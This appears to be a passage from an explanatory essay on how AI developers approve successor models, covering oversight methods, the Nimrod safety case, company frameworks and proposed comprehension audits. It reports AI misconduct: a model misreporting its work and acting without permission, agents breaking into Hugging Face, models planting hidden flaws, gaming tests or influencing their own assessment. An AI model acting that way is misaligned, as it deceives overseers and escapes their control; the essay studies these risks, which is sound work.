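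He argues that removing people can still be the safer choice if two conditions hold. The agents have to be more capable than the people they replace at everything the work requires, including noticing what could go wrong. They also have to be more trustworthy, which means they will remain about as safe during the work as they appeared in tests.

A developer could test the first condition by leaving all AI safety research from 2024 out of an AI's training data and seeing whether the AI could rediscover the results. But people already know which of those results held up, so the test says less about whether they could recognise a new discovery. Clymer expects the second condition to be harder to establish, and he gives four arguments that a developer might combine:

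- The agents behave safely at the start, are not faking it, and can keep one another safe as the work becomes more difficult.
- The agents monitor one another so closely that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to cause serious harm.
- Other agents have already spent the equivalent of years studying whether to hand over the work, under controls that people have tested, and more study is unlikely to change the answer.
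- The agents have rewards and punishments that give them reasons to behave as safely as human staff.

The first argument works by induction. If the agents preserve their safety at one stage as well as people would have, they should be able to do so at the next. But small risks can add up. If each of ten stages has an independent 2% chance of serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 18%. Clymer replies that errors need not accumulate if the agents correct each one before the next stage. He compares this to a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a small push, but says he doesn't know whether AI systems will behave that way.

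The argument also requires that the agents don't all go wrong together. Clymer imagines a persuasive piece of philosophy spreading through a population of identical agents and changing their values, which a person outside the group might have noticed. He therefore requires the agents' failures to be no more correlated with one another than with people's failures. Copies of one model would have difficulty meeting this condition.

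Even if both conditions hold, they show only that the agents are a better choice than the people they replace, who might have been doing the job badly. Clymer accepts this limit because he thinks the absolute level of risk would be too hard to assess, but anyone deciding whether to build the next model at all needs to know how large the risk is.

### Debate and decomposition

Debate and decomposition can help reviewers. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. If one makes a long argument with a false step, the other can point to that step, so the judge may not need to read the rest. Decomposition divides a hard question into smaller ones that people or AI systems can answer separately, then combines the answers.

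AI can help with simpler reviews. Leike reported in 2022 that people found 50% more flaws in a model's work when an AI gave them written criticisms of it. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they had not read. Their accuracy was 60% without help and 88% after two AI systems that had read the story argued for different answers. The systems could quote the story, and software confirmed the quotations were real, but a safety assessment has no comparable text that contains the answer.

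In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested weaker AI systems against stronger ones. They estimated that a system rated 400 points below its opponent on a chess-style scale would win about 52% of debates, but only about 10% of games in which it had to find malicious code. The weaker system's chances therefore depend heavily on the task, and even a 52% success rate would be far too low for deciding whether to build a dangerous model.

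Leike's team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve AI supervision on difficult fuzzy tasks. In January 2026 he reported little progress. The team's best guess was that reasoning did not help on the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable answers, so methods that help people reason could not improve the results. If that is right, the tasks were a poor test of the methods, and there is still no good evidence that the methods work where they matter most for safety research.

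Bowkis and colleagues think that dividing a safety problem into smaller questions might not help people judge it, because some of those questions will still need difficult judgement. A person may have to decide, for example, how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about Agent N+1. Dividing up the problem helps only if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original one, and nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Carlsmith similarly doubts that a large team with no training in physics could judge new work in string theory, however finely someone divides it.

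The other difficulty is combining the answers. Suppose a model can cause harm only if three safeguards all fail, and reviewers correctly judge that each has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of harm is 0.1% if the failures are independent, but 10% if all three fail in the same circumstances. So the reviewers can answer every smaller question correctly and still not know the overall risk to within a factor of 100. Debate usually divides a claim into steps of a logical argument, where one false step defeats the argument. Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that deals satisfactorily with uncertain and connected evidence.

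They suggest testing new methods on questions that are hard for most people but easy for a specialist, who can supply the correct answer. Another test would have agents hide errors in a large collection of papers and have people try to find them with AI help. This would measure how well people can review a whole body of research, which may be very different from how well they review each paper.

### The Nimrod safety case

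These methods can help only if the people who approve an assessment examine it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably come into contact with a very hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared between 2001 and 2005.

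Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official review, published in 2009. He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork, when they were supposed to use it to look for unnoticed dangers. In the ten-papers example, an unquestioned assumption limited what any amount of favourable evidence could show. The assumption that the Nimrod's long record showed it was safe was similar, and it discouraged people from looking for other evidence.

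BAE presented its part of the work as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The safety case included the risk of fire in the compartment where the fire probably started, but rated it as improbable, partly on the grounds that the hot-air duct was under pressure only when the engines were starting. In fact, another system also used the duct during flight. Someone who knew the aircraft and read that entry carefully could have found the mistake.

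The Ministry had hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without properly reading the reports. Its approval gave the Ministry almost no further evidence that the safety case was good, because QinetiQ would probably have approved a bad one just as readily. Haddon-Cave concluded that if the people responsible had prepared the safety case with proper care, they would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

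## How AI developers approve successor models

A company that builds leading AI models has to approve a successor before a large training run, again before its own staff start using the model, and again before customers can. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

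OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European law, describes the evidence OpenAI considers before releasing a model. The company runs automated tests and compares the results with levels it set in advance. Human experts may also attack the model, and outsiders may evaluate it. OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" about whether the model has crossed a threshold. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the tests could not rule it out.

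When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk, it records its reason and the foreseeable conditions that would undermine that reason. Such a record helps only if somebody checks it. In the Nimrod safety case, for example, nobody checked the claim about the hot-air duct.

Under its framework, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts but is not required to, and the framework covers internal use only in some cases. Internal use matters because that is when a model starts helping to build the next one.

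On OpenAI's scale for loss of control, a Tier 2 model can, for example, "insert subtle flaws or hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review". An expert's approval of such a model's code would be little evidence that the model had not planted a flaw. OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory.

Under the Anthropic policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model with certain dangerous abilities, and that it would also do so before widely using a model inside the company that could greatly speed up AI research.

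### How much of the evidence AI produces

The people who approve successor models rely on work that AI increasingly does. Bodkin and colleagues cite company figures showing that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, and AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. In October, according to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

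OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things, and neither company's figure shows how much people understand of the agents' work. Someone can steer an agent by telling it to try again, without reading what it wrote. Both companies also publish how often their staff intervene in agents' work, but these figures include interventions by people who only noticed that a program had crashed. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has said what value of any such measure would make it stop.

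Some researchers say they have largely stopped reading the code. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague, roon, wrote that "we have really no choice but to ask another astra to read/use" the first copy's output, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. Two people's remarks can't show how common this is. But where a second copy of a model reads the code instead of a person, it may well miss the same flaws as the first.

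Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July and placed Anthropic at step 3, moving towards step 4. At step 3, automated reviewers check the work and people deal only with exceptions. At step 4, Claude itself starts most of the agents, which may number in the thousands. Human approval of work that the automated reviewers don't flag is therefore only as reliable as those reviewers.

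When Anthropic approved Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether the model's research ability was dangerous. According to the system card, the report published with the model, most automated tests of that ability had become too easy to rule out a dangerous level. None of the staff surveyed thought that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

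Even if the 16 had been a random sample answering independently, the result would be compatible with about 17% of staff disagreeing. They also worked at the same company with the same model, so they could easily have shared a mistake. Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model to debug the software that tested it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own assessment.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

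On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission more than its predecessor did, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

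GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore both more capable and more deceptive, the combination that the agent in the opening example claimed its recipe would avoid.

The refusal makes OpenAI's other approvals somewhat better evidence. To see why, imagine that an approval process is either careful, stopping 80% of unsound models, or a formality that approves everything, and that both seem equally likely. If 20% of models are unsound, a careful process has a 16% chance of refusing any given model. The chance that it approves ten in a row is

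0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

Suppose an approval process is equally likely to be careful or a formality that approves every model. After it approves ten models in a row, the chance that it is careful falls from 50% to about 15%. If only 2% of models are unsound, the chance falls only to 46%, because a careful process would rarely have reason to refuse one. A single refusal would rule out a formality, whatever the share of unsound models.

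The refusal was also expensive, because the model was more capable than its predecessors and close to launch. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had described both OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing for expected stock-market listings. A process easily swayed by commercial pressure would probably have approved the model.

One refusal doesn't show how often the process approves flawed models, though. The process may stop only models that are visibly worse than their predecessors. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a good way to find new faults, because nobody has to define how honest a model should be, but it can't reveal faults that both models share.

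The refusal also came only after OpenAI had trained the model and found the problems by testing it. Whoever approved the training had presumably approved a design that would not produce a safe enough model. The episode is therefore some evidence that tests before release work, but if anything it suggests that people judged the design poorly beforehand.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. How strongly that approval suggests the model is sound depends partly on what OpenAI did between the two models. Finding and removing the cause of the deception would have made the new model more likely to be sound, whereas adjusting the training until the same tests gave better scores would have been closer to resubmitting a design until it passed.

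### Rules that change along with the models

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had Critical cybersecurity abilities. The company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

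Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. It also began to monitor everything these models did, including their written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of this monitoring at about 20%.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had designated Critical in cybersecurity, but kept the most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI approved a model with an exceptionally dangerous ability, then refused one that was less honest. These decisions are compatible because a company can restrict who uses a dangerous ability but has fewer ways to protect users from a model that misreports its own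 work.

OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the same time. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI said the team still existed.

Pu and colleagues warn that when an AI revises its self-improvement procedure, earlier checks may no longer be valid. A similar problem arises when a company revises its approval procedure. OpenAI's summer changes seem to have made its procedure stricter, which should make later approvals better evidence. But because the procedure changed, nobody can estimate its current false-pass rate from its earlier record.

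On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The review would take place before the model is finished, which is when the approval of GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have gone wrong.

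The documentation would still have to rely on imperfect evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to make a model misbehave. Each has weaknesses. For example, a model may recognise a fixed test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, therefore describes several layers of protection, from isolating models during research to monitoring them in use.

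### What a waiting period would give reviewers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposed that the whole industry wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

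Reviewers could use this time to rerun experiments, read code and watch the new model work before it influences its successor. Rare faults would also have more chances to appear. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks and staff give the model 2,000 tasks a day, the fault has an 18% chance of appearing on the first day and a 94% chance of appearing within 14 days, though somebody still has to notice it. A fault that appears only when the model has a real opportunity to do serious harm may not show up in ordinary work, however long people wait.

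Extra time doesn't make reviewers more independent or more willing to look for problems. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence spent about four years on the Nimrod safety case and still missed the fire risk. Extra time may not reduce the backlog either if agents keep working. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during its delay, so there may be more to review at the end. A delay is therefore more useful if the developer decides beforehand what reviewers must finish before work resumes.

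In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed a compulsory delay and limits on the computing power for research into more capable AI. Bodkin and colleagues object that neither this proposal nor the related ones they discuss makes continued development depend on evidence that people understand what they are building.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose getting that evidence by examining people. A comprehension audit covers one contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. Hundreds of agents may have produced the contribution, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it.

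The auditors would work inside the company for months and follow its experiments, code and upcoming approvals. They might choose a contribution at random, because it is important or new, or because people seem to be paying less attention to it. They would prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram.

The meeting lasts about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. If they learned something only after the work was approved, they have to say so. At least one of them must answer adequately on each important aspect. They need a deep understanding of the design, the behaviour of the code and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since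 often nobody in the field can.

The auditors then give one of three grades:

- **Pass.** The team understands every important aspect that the auditors examined, though it may have minor gaps.
- **Conditional pass.** The team has a gap in a less critical area, or an expert has left, and the team must fix this by a deadline.
- **Failure.** The team has a significant gap in something important.

After a failure, the company may not release or internally use any system that depends on the contribution until the team shows that it understands the work. The halt continues during any appeal. A team that doesn't attend in time also faces a halt. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's right to release systems, and the company must withdraw affected releases. The auditors don't report individuals for discipline, because people who fear punishment would have more reason to bluff.

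Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose program tries many training settings and passes the best model to other teams. The lead explains the design well and says that the program excludes any run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where it does this, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore be selected partly on filled-in scores, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even though a person had reviewed every code change. Claude Fable drafted the example, so it shows how an audit should work but is not evidence that real audits would find such faults.

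### Review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are reviewing less carefully. They studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before programming agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, about the same share as in 2024. The review rate for changes that did show signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when projects with more regular contributors counted for more. Among accounts that submit changes in bulk, the review rate fell from about half to below 30%.

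The number of comments per line reviewed fell much more. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments for every thousand lines. By June 2026, they wrote about 1.8 on changes with no sign of AI and 1.4 on changes with some sign of AI. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor went from submitting about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700.

If those figures apply to the same work, reviewers wrote at least as many comments in total as before, and perhaps 30% more. They seem to have spread similar effort over nearly three times as much code. Comment counts are only indirect evidence of attention, because an AI tool may have fixed small faults before a person saw the code. Comments also declined for changes that showed no sign of AI use, which suggests another cause, though the detection method misses a good deal of AI use. The pattern may also be different in a developer's private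 code.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a sample. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f, so n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a chance d of finding at least one failure, the auditors need

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ d

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the smallest number of audits:

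n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

For a failure rate of 25% and a 99% chance of finding one, this is 4.605/0.288, or just over 16. Sixteen audits fall very slightly short, so the auditors need 17. The table that Bodkin and colleagues give follows from the same formula:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
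| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors always recognise a team that doesn't understand its work. If they recognise only 70% of such teams, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 17.5%, and they need 24 audits instead of 17.

It also assumes a random sample. Suppose two of a company's eight teams understand none of their work, and the other six understand all of theirs. If the auditors hold all 17 audits in two randomly chosen teams, they have a 54% chance of missing both of the teams that don't understand their work and finding no failures. Spreading the audits across teams avoids this.

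Finding one failure doesn't show that the other contributions are sound. If 50 of 200 contributions would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random will find about four of them and leave about 46. Bodkin and colleagues intend the first failure to prompt closer scrutiny, so the benefit depends on what the company does next. Even if all 17 pass, the failure rate could be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence.

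### Understanding an unsound design

A team can pass a comprehension audit with an unsound design. In another fictional example from Bodkin and colleagues, an engineer reruns a test because the first run showed a six-point swing on one benchmark. The second run, with a new random seed on a different machine, gives a normal score, and the engineer reports that score. Under questioning, the engineer admits that nothing justifies discarding the first result.

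The team still passes. The auditors recommend more careful work, but treat the mistake as an error of scientific judgement by someone who understands what happened. This keeps the grades a measure of understanding and removes a reason to hide problems. But it also lets a team pass when its evidence does not support its claim, so a company would be wrong to treat a pass as approval of the result.

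Comprehension may still improve approvals indirectly. If an engineer is as likely to find a recipe's one serious flaw as the *BMJ* referees were to find each planted error, the engineer will miss it 71% of the time, and approval will raise confidence in the recipe only from 80% to 85%. If a deep understanding doubled the engineer's chance of finding the flaw, the engineer would miss it 42% of the time, and approval would raise confidence to about 90%. Nobody has measured whether understanding has an effect of that size. A developer could test this by planting flaws in work under review and comparing how often they are found by reviewers who recently took an audit and by reviewers who did not.

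The audits are also untested. Bodkin and colleagues want to begin with a pilot of 22 contributions, which has a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. They also want two auditors to agree on at least 90% of their ratings. But the auditors could agree because they miss the same things. If the pilot found no failures, it would not show whether the staff understood their work or the audit had failed to notice that they didn't. Including a few people who had deliberately not studied the work they were presenting would help to distinguish these possibilities.

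The pilot would take about three months and, excluding setup, about 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 from the company's staff. That is about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, a small amount of time for a company that uses weeks of computing on one training run. Finding qualified auditors would be harder. At the pilot's rate of two audits a week, it would take 45 weeks to complete the 90 audits needed to be nearly certain of detecting a 5% failure rate.

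The estimate leaves out the time teams would also spend learning work they might otherwise have left to AI. This learning would probably take the most time, though the audits are supposed to encourage it.

Amodei's waiting periods look rather short by comparison. Two auditors working at that rate could do four audits in 14 days. If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, the auditors would have a 34% chance of finding at least one failure. In 90 days they could do about 25 audits, which would raise the chance to about 93%.

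### Outside assurance and the law

An internal auditor may face pressure not to delay a release, and an outside auditor may depend on the developer for payment or access. Bodkin and colleagues therefore prefer mandatory audits by outsiders the developer does not choose. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

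Existing standards have different requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a voluntary standard for outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues have proposed four levels of assurance, from AAL-1 (limited) to AAL-4 (very high). At AAL-2 and above, auditors have months of deep access and can interview staff.

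| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | What they don't establish |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has processes for managing AI | Whether staff understand their work |
| AEF-1 | Whether an evaluator had enough independence, access and transparency | How the developer built the system |
| AAL-2 and above | Systems, records and working practices, over months | Whether staff can explain a particular design |
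| Comprehension audit | Whether the responsible people can explain a contribution | Whether the contribution is sound |

None of the four requires anyone to measure how often the developer's reviewers approve a bad design, although AAL-2 auditors would have the access to do it.

Other industries already test people's knowledge. Operators of American nuclear reactors, for example, need a licence. But engineers understand the principles of a reactor much better than those of a large neural network. Banks also have well-established guidance for checking their mathematical models, but American regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents when they revised it in 2026.

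American state law mainly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Both laws cover risks from models that a developer uses only internally. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, neither law specifies which safeguards developers must use or provides a way to verify that they follow their own policies. Early drafts required audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

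The newsletter's author thought this was probably better, because the drafts did not settle who would perform the audits or how auditors would stay independent. But the author also compared the result to a law that makes companies publish their accounts without having anyone check them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, the campaign group The Midas Project accused the company within 24 hours of breaking SB 53, and there was no trusted body to settle the dispute.

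In July, Illinois adopted the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In Europe, Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, but it doesn't specify how much those people must understand. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for leading AI developers that requires staff to show they understand what they are building before development continues.
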